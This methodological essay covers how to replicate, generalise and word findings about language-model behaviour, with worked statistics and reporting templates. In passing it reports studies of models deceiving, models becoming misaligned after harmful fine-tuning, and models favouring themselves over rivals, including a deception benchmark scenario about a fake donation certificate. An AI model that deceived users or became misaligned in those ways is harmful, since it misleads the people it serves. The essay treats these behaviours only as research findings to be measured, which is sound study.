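### Does the same score mean the same thing?

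Measurement invariance means that the same score indicates the same level of a trait in every group. Psychologists test for it because people in different countries may understand a questionnaire differently, or may be more or less inclined to agree with whatever it asks. Researchers who give questionnaires to language models have the same problem. A simple version of the theory describes the answer to each question as:

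answer = ν + λ × trait + noise

Here λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ν is the answer when the trait level is zero. Both can differ between models.

| What is the same in both models | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|
| The same questions depend on the same trait | Whether both models have something like this trait |
| Also λ for each question | How much the trait changes, if ν stays fixed within each model |
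| Also ν for each question | The average level of the trait |

Suppose a questionnaire measures caution by asking models to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with "I double-check my work" and "I act without thinking". Model A answers 4 and 2. Model B, which agrees with everything, answers 5 and 5. On the first statement alone, B looks more cautious. After the second score is reversed, A has 4 and 4, while B has 5 and 1. B's average of 3 reflects its tendency to agree, not moderate caution. Every questionnaire for models should include reversed statements, and researchers should vary the order of the answer options.

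The usual statistical tests of invariance rely on correlations between answers from many respondents, but a model is arguably a single respondent. Asking it the same questions 500 times mostly measures its randomness. Giving it 500 personas produces more variation, but the results may describe how it plays characters rather than how it behaves by default. A questionnaire validated on people therefore has to be validated again for each model.

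Benchmarks can fail in the same way. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios that test whether models deceive. In 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the model needed. In one of these, the model is asked to show a tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. Only the judge is told that the donation never happened. A model that helps may believe the user, so the scenario measures whether the model is suspicious more than whether it is honest.

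The most practical test is to compare scores with behaviour. The harmful models that Weckauff and colleagues studied would score very differently on a questionnaire about values, because only some of them described themselves as misaligned. Likewise, if two models both score 4 for risk-taking, but one makes risky choices in 10% of trials and the other in 40%, researchers should compare the choices instead of the scores.

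## What makes a test on another model a replication?

A test on another model is a replication if researchers look for the same effect, measure it in the same way, and say in advance which result would count against the claim. If they don't say this in advance, they can always attribute a weak or missing effect to normal variation between models.

### Four tests

People use the word "replication" for at least four tests, which bear on different parts of a claim.

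| Test | If the effect appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same model instance | The original result was probably not a fluke or a coding error | The original claim about this model is in doubt |
| Train the same design again with a new seed | The design and data tend to produce the effect | The effect may depend on chance in training, but the first network may still have it |
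| Test another model in the family | The effect is not limited to one size or version | The effect may be limited to the original version, and a claim about the whole family is wrong |
| Test another family | The effect is not peculiar to one developer | A claim about all models is wrong, but the claim about the original family stands |

A rerun is more informative with new prompts. At temperature zero, the old prompts will produce nearly the same answers, so rerunning them mostly checks the code.

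*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) reran an earlier study on Llama and also tested other model families. The earlier study had found three effects of ethical instructions in a Llama model with Japanese prompts. All three recurred in Llama, but GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not show the same pattern, so the paper calls the pattern specific to one model.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Most results in the other models were inconclusive, which doesn't show that the effects are absent. One of the three effects had a standardised size of 0.80 in Llama and 0.43 in Sonnet, again with Japanese prompts. The clearest reversals, in GPT-4o mini and Qwen3, came from English prompts, so the prompt language may have mattered as well as the model.

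### What to keep and what to retune

Some settings have to change from model to model. Layer 32 may be in the middle of one network and near the end of another. A steering strength that is mild in one model can make another incoherent. Each chat model also has its own prompt template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. These settings only serve to apply the same treatment, so researchers can adjust them for each model.

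Everything used to decide whether the treatment worked has to stay fixed, including the definition of the effect, the instrument (the test questions, the judge and the scoring threshold) and the analysis, with its rules for excluding answers.

Researchers who retune a method for a new model should use different prompts from the ones they test it on. Suppose a steering vector has no effect in the new model, and researchers try ten strengths on the test prompts. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the ten will show an effect of 4.6 points on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings on separate prompts, preferably with a manipulation check instead of the effect itself, then freezing the settings and running the test prompts once. The report should say how many settings they tried in each model, because the effect is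 more likely to show up in a model after fifty attempts than after one.

A test sometimes has to be reworded for each model to keep its meaning the same. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models favour themselves over their rivals. The test on Llama used "Llama" for the self and "Qwen" for the other, and the test on Qwen swapped the names. The main findings recurred in open-weight models from four additional families, and the paper concludes that self-preference is typical and "perhaps even universal". But even if the four families had been chosen at random, four successes out of four would only support the claim that more than 47% of families have it.

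### Is 9 points a failure to replicate 20?

Suppose a study finds that an intervention raises the error rate by 20 percentage points, and a second study finds a rise of 9, each with a standard error of 3. The second estimate is three standard errors above zero, so the second study also finds an effect in the same direction. Whether the size of that effect is surprising depends on which model the second study tested.

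If both studies used the same model, only sampling error should separate the two estimates:

z = (20 − 9) / √(3² + 3²) = 11 / 4.2 = 2.6

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time, so the researchers should look for another cause, such as an unannounced update to the model or a difference in the prompts. The first estimate may also be too high if its authors published it because it was large.

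If the studies used two different models, the true effects can differ too. Suppose the between-model standard deviation, τ, is 8 points. Its square enters the formula twice, since both models can depart from the average:

z = 11 / √(3² + 3² + 8² + 8²) = 11 / 12.1 = 0.9

Now a gap of 11 points or more would occur over a third of the time, so it needs no explanation. A new training seed falls between these cases. If scores from training runs of the same design have a standard deviation of 3 points, z is 1.8.

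### Does a large τ excuse any result?

A sceptic could object that this reasoning protects the original claim from almost any evidence. With a τ of 8, even a new estimate of −3 would be compatible with the original 20. A τ of 2.6 is enough to bring z for the gap between 20 and 9 below the usual cutoff of 1.96. A researcher who chooses τ after seeing the second result can therefore make almost any result look compatible with the original.

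The objection is right about what the comparison can show. Researchers can partly answer it by taking τ from earlier studies of several models before they run the new test. Also, anyone who defends the original finding by appealing to a large τ has to give up the claim that the effect is large in nearly every model. If the average effect is 14.5 points, halfway between the two results, and τ is 8, then about 12% of models have an effect below 5 points.

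The researchers also ask whether the effect in the new model is too small to matter, a question that doesn't involve τ. Before the test, they state the smallest effect that would count, based on what the finding is for. If a developer would not change anything for fewer than 5 extra errors per hundred answers, the threshold is 5 percentage points. They then run an equivalence test. In its usual form, the test shows that the effect is too small to matter if the whole 90% confidence interval around the estimate lies between −5 and 5 points.

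The table shows four possible results with a standard error of 1.5 points.

| Estimate | 90% interval | Conclusion about the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.5 to 11.5 | The effect is large enough to count |
| 4 | 1.5 to 6.5 | Undecided |
| 1 | −1.5 to 3.5 | Any effect is too small to count |
| −8 | −10.5 to −5.5 | The effect runs the other way |

The result of 1 is a real failure to replicate, whatever the value of τ. With the original standard error of 3, though, the interval would extend 4.9 points on each side, so the equivalence test would succeed only if the estimate were almost exactly zero. The interval around the estimate of 9 would run from 4.1 to 13.9, which doesn't quite establish an effect of at least 5 points either. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many prompts, so researchers should check that they can run that many before they promise a conclusive result.

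### Old prompting tricks on newer models

A test that changes several things at once is hard to interpret, as an early set of replications shows. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested five published claims about how prompts affect a model's reasoning. In June 2024, they ran 150 error-free questions from each of five benchmarks on six models that are now long out of date: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

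The best-known claim came from Kojima and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that the chain-of-thought prompt "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy by an average of 35.93% across 17 models. Vaugrante and colleagues found an average improvement of 0%. With 4,500 answers in each condition, the uncertainty is probably less than 2 points either way, so the models they tested clearly did not show the large gain.

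But the result does not refute the original finding, which came from GPT-3 and other models of its generation. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers had since trained models to reason step by step without being asked. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it, so it may already have done some of the reasoning in the control condition. If so, the instruction had become redundant, but step-by-step reasoning may still have been useful.

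Another technique, Re-Reading, repeats the question in the prompt. It produced a significant gain in both Llama 3 models but in none of the others, including GPT-3.5, for which the original study had reported a benefit. That benefit averaged only 2.7% across the GPT models. With 750 questions and an accuracy of around 80%, a true gain of 2.7 points would be significant only about a quarter of the time. The GPT-3.5 result is therefore weak evidence that Re-Reading failed to replicate, whereas the chain-of-thought result is strong evidence that the gain did not carry over.

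Two of the other tests used a different measure from the original study. The evidence for ExpertPrompting, which tells the model to answer as an expert, came from ratings of answer quality, but Vaugrante and colleagues measured accuracy. They found an average gain of 1%, which is little evidence of whether the answers read better. The claim that models give worse answers to users who seem uneducated came from a test of truthfulness, which they replaced with reasoning questions. Again they found almost no difference.

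Li, Wang and colleagues claimed in 2023 that emotional phrases such as "This is very important to my career" improved performance by 115%. In their most decisive check, which needed no new model, Vaugrante and colleagues went back to the published numbers and found that this figure came from picking the best of eleven phrases. The average improvement across all the phrases on the same benchmark was 4.42%. Rechecking the original numbers takes little work and can show that there is no large effect to replicate.

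### When published studies will not run again

Rerunning the original model should be the easiest of the four tests, but often it isn't possible. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, examined 85 articles from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with seemingly complete code and data. They could run only five of these 18. They partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

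Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five experiments up to 30 times and checked whether the published values fell within the middle 95% of the new ones. The table gives one measure from each study.

| Original study | Task | Published value | Range of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Translating Python into other languages, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Summarising PHP code, quality score | 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 |
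| Siddiq and colleagues | Writing text-search patterns, equivalence score | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Finding security flaws, precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reading computer logs, accuracy score | 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 |

The last two rows show a weakness of this criterion. Zhou and colleagues' value passes partly because the reruns vary so much that almost any value would. Xiao and colleagues' value fails, although it is within about 0.02 of every rerun, because their system gives nearly the same score each time. It would have been more sensible to judge both values against a stated smallest difference that matters.

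Reruns of Ahmed and colleagues' study changed its conclusion as well as its numbers. Their method of adding information to the prompt had beaten a simpler baseline, but in the reruns it did worse than the baseline for Python and PHP and kept only a slight advantage for Java. Reruns of Siddiq and colleagues' study did not reproduce 21 of 26 published values but showed the same trends.

Most of the 85 articles did not reach this stage. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover. Eight did not name the model, and only 29 reported the temperature. Among the 18 that seemed complete, ten did not specify the exact version of the model in their code. Awards for good research materials were an unreliable guide, since about half of the materials the conferences had certified as reusable no longer met the requirements a year later.

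Pan and colleagues reported an 80% success rate with GPT-4 but didn't say which version they used. Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one, and their success rate was about 50%. We can't say why the rate fell, because the versions may differ. If they do, the second study tested another model in the same family.

### What closed models allow

Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with research on closed models, and each one undermines a different part of replication.

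A rerun may not use the same model as the original study, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. A provider can also withdraw a model, and findings about it can then never be checked on that model again. OpenAI says that a dated version of a model stays stable once a user selects it. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test this but found too few studies that specified a dated version. Besides stable versions, Michaelov and colleagues want guaranteed access to old versions and some reason to trust the guarantee. They know of no provider that offers all three.

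If the original model is gone, testing many other models may be the best option left. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) revisited an experiment on whether a model can track a story character's false beliefs. The original study used a single OpenAI model that is no longer available, but it published the human participants' individual answers, so the new study could compare 41 open-weight models with the same human data.

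The credit assignment problem affects comparisons between models. If two closed products behave differently, the reason may be the instructions and tools around the networks, or how each product selects words from its network's predictions. Users can't see any of these. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outside researchers to solve this problem at present.

Because of the information restriction problem, researchers may have to change the test. To test whether an open model has learned a rule of grammar, they can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. Closed models rarely provide these probabilities, so researchers have to ask the model which sentence is correct. Earlier research suggests that this different task favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. A closed model might therefore appear to do better than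 an open one just because the test changed.

Michaelov and colleagues draw these conclusions about what each type of model can support:

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour can occur | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the version is fixed | Yes |
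| Compare models | Only in principle, if researchers can also separate the network from the product | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes, but may require training data or code |

They make an exception for research on how products affect people, which has to use the products people have. Researchers can also compare closed products as whole products if the versions are fixed and nobody claims to know why the products differ.

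Even when a model's weights are open, differences in hardware, software or numerical precision can change its answers, and the developer can take down the download page. Researchers should therefore record where and when they got the weights, and keep a copy if they can.

If an effect appears in five dated versions of a closed product over two years, that is some evidence about the next version, so someone who studies closed models might find this framework too strict. But the evidence is about a series of products, and it gives no reason to attribute the effect to the network rather than to the hidden instructions.

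### A checklist that leaves generality optional

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 things that a study should report. A panel of 68 experts rated 29 candidate items, and an enlarged panel of 80 then voted on a revised list. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included.

The exact model version and date of access received every vote, and the exact prompts received 98.8%. The list also includes settings such as temperature, the number of runs, any memory kept between sessions, human checks of the model's output, answer processing, and code sharing. A study that reported all of this would avoid many of the failures that Angermeir and colleagues found.

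The checklist covers generality in much less detail. An item on comparing the results with other models or methods got only 48.8% of the votes, and one on justifying the choice of model got 53.8%. Both are now optional. Researchers are not required to report which models their conclusion covers, whether they tried others, or how much the results differed between models.

A reasonable explanation is that the checklist also covers studies that use a model as a tool, for example to label survey answers. Those labels need to be accurate, but the finding is not about models. Several experts told Feuerriegel and colleagues informally that they had voted against items they considered valuable because those items did not apply to every study. However, a researcher making a claim about language models could complete all 14 items after testing only one model.

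Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist that starts closer to the problem, with whether any main result depends on a model's behaviour generalising. Implicit claims count too, such as attributing a trait to a model. If any result does depend on this, researchers have to show that the model is identified, stable and available to others, and that they know enough about it to support the claim. But this checklist doesn't require a reference population or separate results for each model either.

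### The minimum record

A study that makes a claim across models should publish at least the following:

- The exact version of every model, with the provider or download source and the dates of the first and last test. For open weights, add the numerical precision and the software.
- Every model tried, with the reason for dropping any of them.
- The estimate and standard error for each model, on the same scale, with the number of prompts and training runs behind it.
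- The full prompts, system instructions and templates, along with the settings chosen for each model and the data used to choose them.
- Every output, with the score it received and the version of the judge that gave it.
- The number of answers excluded from each model, the rule for excluding them, and the excluded answers themselves.

*Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this standard for versions and settings. It gives the exact collection dates for each group of models, lists the model identifiers, and reports that one model had to run at temperature 1.0 while the others ran at 0.7. It also includes a caution that a provider may update a model during the collection period, so results may differ even when the identifiers match.

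Researchers can't recreate a model's raw outputs once it has been withdrawn. If the outputs are saved, someone can still apply a better judge, a different threshold or a new definition years later. Conversation transcripts received 66.2% of the experts' votes for the behavioural science checklist, one vote short of becoming a required item.

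## How should the claim be worded?

The sentences that state a finding about several models should give the number of models, the direction and range of the effect, and the name of any exception, rather than just saying "language models do X." Many readers see only those sentences, and some see only a chatbot's summary of them.

### What a generic sentence leaves out

Linguists call a sentence like "language models flatter their users" a generic. It describes a whole kind without giving a quantity such as "some", "most" or "75%". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example "children like sweets", which could refer to some children, most of them or all.

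*Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) contrasts generics, which tolerate exceptions, with universal claims. A single caesarean birth refutes "all women give birth vaginally", but people still accept "women give birth vaginally". In earlier experiments with sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", people needed little evidence to accept a generic, but when they read one, they took it to describe almost every member of the kind.

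A researcher who has seen an effect in three models can write "language models do X" in good faith, but readers will apply it to nearly every model. The sentence is also hard to refute. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed after harmful fine-tuning, which counts against "all open-weight models become misaligned". Someone who wrote only "open-weight models become misaligned" could dismiss it as an exception.

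Even the term "LLM" is vague. In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) point out that researchers have no agreed definition of a large language model. They propose that it must be able to generate text, have learned from a large amount of text (they suggest at least a billion tokens), and be useful for other tasks. BERT meets that definition, and so do old programs that predict the next word by counting short sequences of words, though few people who write "LLMs do X" mean to include them.

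Rogers and Luccioni then examine five common claims, including that LLMs are robust and that they achieve the best results on language tasks. They object that the caveats appear much less often than the claims, though they don't call the claims completely false. On a set of language tests called SuperGLUE, for example, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with a few examples in its prompt, while a fine-tuned model called RoBERTa scored 84.6. Both are LLMs by Rogers and Luccioni's definition, so no one could have learned which approach to use from the claim that "LLMs achieve the best results". The scores are years out of date, but people still write claims in this form.

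Psychologists also use generics often. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues found them in 89% of the research summaries from nearly 1,150 psychology articles (*Generic language in scientific communication*, 2019). In UC Santa Cruz's account of the study (2019), Callanan contrasts "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with the generic "What 5-year-olds do". According to TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate*, small changes in wording like this, including a switch from past to present tense, affected how important readers thought a finding was. Wilson warns in *Constraints on generality* (2020) that people may lose confidence in science when they discover that a conclusion holds only under certain conditions.

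Some generics are fine. "Language models assign probabilities to tokens" is true because of what these models are.

### How summaries lose the qualifications

Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarise research abstracts. The four older models received 100 abstracts from science journals and 100 from medical journals, while the six newer ones received only the medical abstracts. Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles, for a total of 4,900 summaries. A summary counted as too broad if it replaced a quantified claim with a generic one, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation, when the original had done none of these. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the original conclusions were justified.

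The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. A dash means the second request was not tried.

| Source | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
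| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader in five of the six models and narrower only in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

In one case, an abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as effective and safe for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

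Medical experts had already summarised the 100 full articles for a journal digest, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

However, the study's own conclusion about Claude is too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, while those of six other models did. But ChatGPT-4.5, with 41 broad summaries, just reached significance (p = 0.047), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40, just missed it (p = 0.064). Claude 3.7 Sonnet also broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of only two. If both changes were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand studies. It would be more accurate to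 say that Claude 2 did not broaden conclusions overall, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about as often as ChatGPT-4.5.

All ten models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Before publishing, researchers can ask a few current models to summarise their abstract and check which limits the summaries omit. The most common change in the study was replacing a quantity with a generic statement, so even a count in the abstract may be left out. A warning near the end of the paper is probably more likely to be left out.

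### Four claims and the evidence they need

In the templates below, X is the treatment, Y is the measured behaviour, and Z is the form it takes.

| Claim | Evidence | Template |
|---|---|---|
| One model did this | A documented case with the version, date, prompts and number of trials | "X raised Y from a% to b% in model M, mainly in the form of Z." |
| All or some tested models did this | A separate estimate for each model under comparable conditions, and a test that supports the count | "X raised Y in u of the n models we tested, by a to b points. The exception was M. The main form was Z in some models (named) and W in the others." |
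| Models of a stated kind tend to do this | A defined reference population and a reason why the tested models can stand in for it | "In models of kind K, X tends to raise Y, by m points on average with a standard deviation of s between models. The most common form is Z." |
| A new model will probably do this, within a stated range | All of the above, and enough models to estimate how much the effect varies | "In another model of kind K, we expect X to change Y by a to b points, mainly in the form of Z." |

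The wording has to match the evidence. One case supports "GPT-4o can do this" but not "language models can do this", which many readers will take as a claim about all models.

For the misalignment study by Domingues and colleagues, the second template gives: "Harmful fine-tuning raised the overall misalignment score in seven of eight models, by 0.079 to 0.565. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, with a change of 0.001. Deception rose most in six of the seven models, and hallucination rose most in the seventh, Ministral-3-14B."

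The fourth template would not be much use for that study. A prediction interval calculated from the eight overall scores runs from about −0.21 to 0.66, so almost any result for a ninth model would fall inside it. A prediction about content, such as that deception will rise more than help with CBRN weapons, could be more informative. This happened in all seven models that shifted, but a new model could easily show the opposite.

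### Rewriting a sentence about personas

Suppose a draft about the Assistant Axis contains the sentence "Language models share the same assistant persona." It can be corrected in five steps.

1. Name the models: "Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B share the same assistant persona."
2. Replace the interpretation with what the researchers measured: "In these three models, roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant."
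3. Add the direction: "Fantastical characters were the least like it."
4. Add the size of the agreement: "The roles had nearly the same arrangement in every model (correlations above 0.92)."
5. Add what varied: "The second-largest difference between roles matched closely only in Qwen and Llama."

The full version reads, "In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant, and fantastical characters resembled it least. The roles were arranged in nearly the same way in all three models (correlations above 0.92), but the second-largest difference between roles matched closely only in Qwen and Llama."

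This wording is much longer than the original but still fits in an abstract. It makes no prediction about a fourth model, because three models are too few to support a useful prediction.

### Title, abstract, figure and limitations

The title should give the number or kind of models, as in "A shared assistant axis in three open-weight language models". The published title refers to the default persona "of Language Models", and the abstract reports the axis "across several different models", where "three" would have been shorter and more exact.

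The abstract needs the range and the main exception as well as the count. Ren and colleagues do this well for their main result, reporting that 37.7% to 76.3% of test scenarios still shifted. But their abstract gives only the average, 25.5 percentage points, for the effect of swapping colour labels on two investment brochures. The sentence could instead read "by 26 to 54 points in three of five models and by less than 4 in the other two".

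The main figure should show every model, since people often copy figures into slides without the text. In their opening figure, Lu and colleagues map personas for Llama 3.3 70B alone, and they say only in the caption that the pattern also occurs in other models. Three small maps side by side would let readers see what the models share and where Gemma differs.

Exceptions that the researchers found belong in the abstract, because readers need them to understand the result. Anything they did not test, such as closed models, goes in the limitations section.

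Both papers also include a warning about generality. Lu and colleagues warn that the first principal component may not measure closeness to the assistant in other models, so they recommend subtracting the average role from the default assistant instead. This advice is useful because it identifies the step that could fail, offers an alternative, and appears in the part of the paper that someone repeating the work would read.

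However, the warning gives no criterion for deciding that a model lacks an Assistant Axis. Subtracting one average from another almost always leaves some difference, so the recommended method will produce an axis in practically any chat model. The claim becomes testable only if researchers also predict how the axis will behave. They could predict that it will line up with the first component, or that steering along it will change the model's persona, and state how large a result they expect.

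Ren and colleagues write that their pooled values "should not be read as a universal constant". That hedge would be weak on its own, but they also give prediction intervals, so readers know what range of results to expect from a new model. Only for the two prompt formats whose intervals include zero do they warn that a new model family could show an influence near zero. The main drawback is that this warning is deep in an appendix.

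### Stating where the finding should hold

Psychologists have a standard format for this information. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposes that every empirical paper include a COG statement, which identifies the populations the findings apply to and explains why. A methods section usually reports where the participants came from, such as one university's pool of psychology students. The COG statement adds whether the same result is expected in all students, all adults or some other group.

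The statement should cover known limits and any others that experts would consider likely, even if nobody has tested them. Authors also have to distinguish generality they have observed from generality they expect on theoretical grounds. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay would treat the expected generality as "not yet supported". The four parts of the statement adapt easily to language models.

| Psychology | Language models |
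|---|---|
| Participants | Model families, sizes, stage of training, open or closed weights |
| Materials | Prompts, test questions and training data, including their language |
| Procedures | Fine-tuning method, prompt template, temperature and judge |
| Historical context | Model versions and test dates |

A statement for the misalignment study might read:

> We expect harmful fine-tuning with our method to increase misaligned behaviour in most open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It did so in seven models from four developers. It may not do so in models where our method reaches few attention components, such as Qwen3.8-27B. We can't predict the size of the increase, but we expect deception to increase more than assistance with CBRN weapons. We did not test closed models. The two newest models changed least, so later releases may also change less.

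SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* likewise begin with a clear description of the population. They also recommend that authors who want to generalise discuss how their sample's characteristics might affect the result. These characteristics include nationality and social status for people, and would include the developer and training data for models.

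A COG statement can still leave out variation within the population. In a study that Simons, Shoda and Lindsay use as an example, people were on average more willing to help someone who showed more distress, but a sizeable minority were reliably less willing. The sample statement describes the videos and students to which the result should apply, but omits this minority. A statement about models should therefore include the expected range of the effect and any reversals.

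Simons, Shoda and Lindsay suggest ending with a standard sentence saying that the authors have no reason to think the results depend on anything else. Researchers who study language models should use this sentence more cautiously. If a developer has not disclosed how it trained a model, researchers may have no reason to suspect a dependence only because they had no way to look for one.

### Can a claim be too careful?

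Some researchers will object that so much qualification hides real regularities. No experiment could contradict the sentence "Fine-tuning may, in some models and under certain conditions, contribute to behaviour that could be considered misaligned," and readers couldn't learn from it that seven of eight models shifted. A blunt claim such as "narrow fine-tuning misaligns language models" is at least easy to remember, and it might prompt someone to look for a counterexample.

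Simons, Shoda and Lindsay reply that psychology has already tried making general claims first and adding the limits later, and that this failed because strong claims tend to persist after research reveals their limits. The blunt claim is also harder to refute than it looks, because it is a generic statement and its defenders can accept a counterexample and still keep it. Adding "all" would let a single counterexample refute the claim, but few researchers would be willing to write that.

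The objection does apply to vague hedges, though. They protect the author without informing the reader, and a specific statement can usually replace them.

| Vague hedge | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "Several models" | "Three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion weights" |
| "Models may become misaligned" | "Seven of eight models became misaligned, and Qwen3.8-27B did not" |
| "The effect varies between models" | "In another model, we expect a ratio between −0.02 and 0.16" |
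| "More research is needed" | "A susceptible model in which deception rose less than help with CBRN weapons would count against our claim" |

The replacements are riskier for the author because each one could be wrong, but they make the regularity easier to see. It helps to state the regularity before the exception, so that readers don't have to work through a list of conditions to learn what the researchers found.

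Authors could still misuse a list of constraints by saying after every failed replication that the new model was never in the population. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2018) point out in *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* that people can interpret differences in procedure flexibly once they know the result. Stating the constraints in the original paper prevents this. Authors who add an exception only after a failed test should say so and state the narrower claim. A claim that needs a new exception for every second model is no longer a general finding, and the authors should publish the list of results instead.
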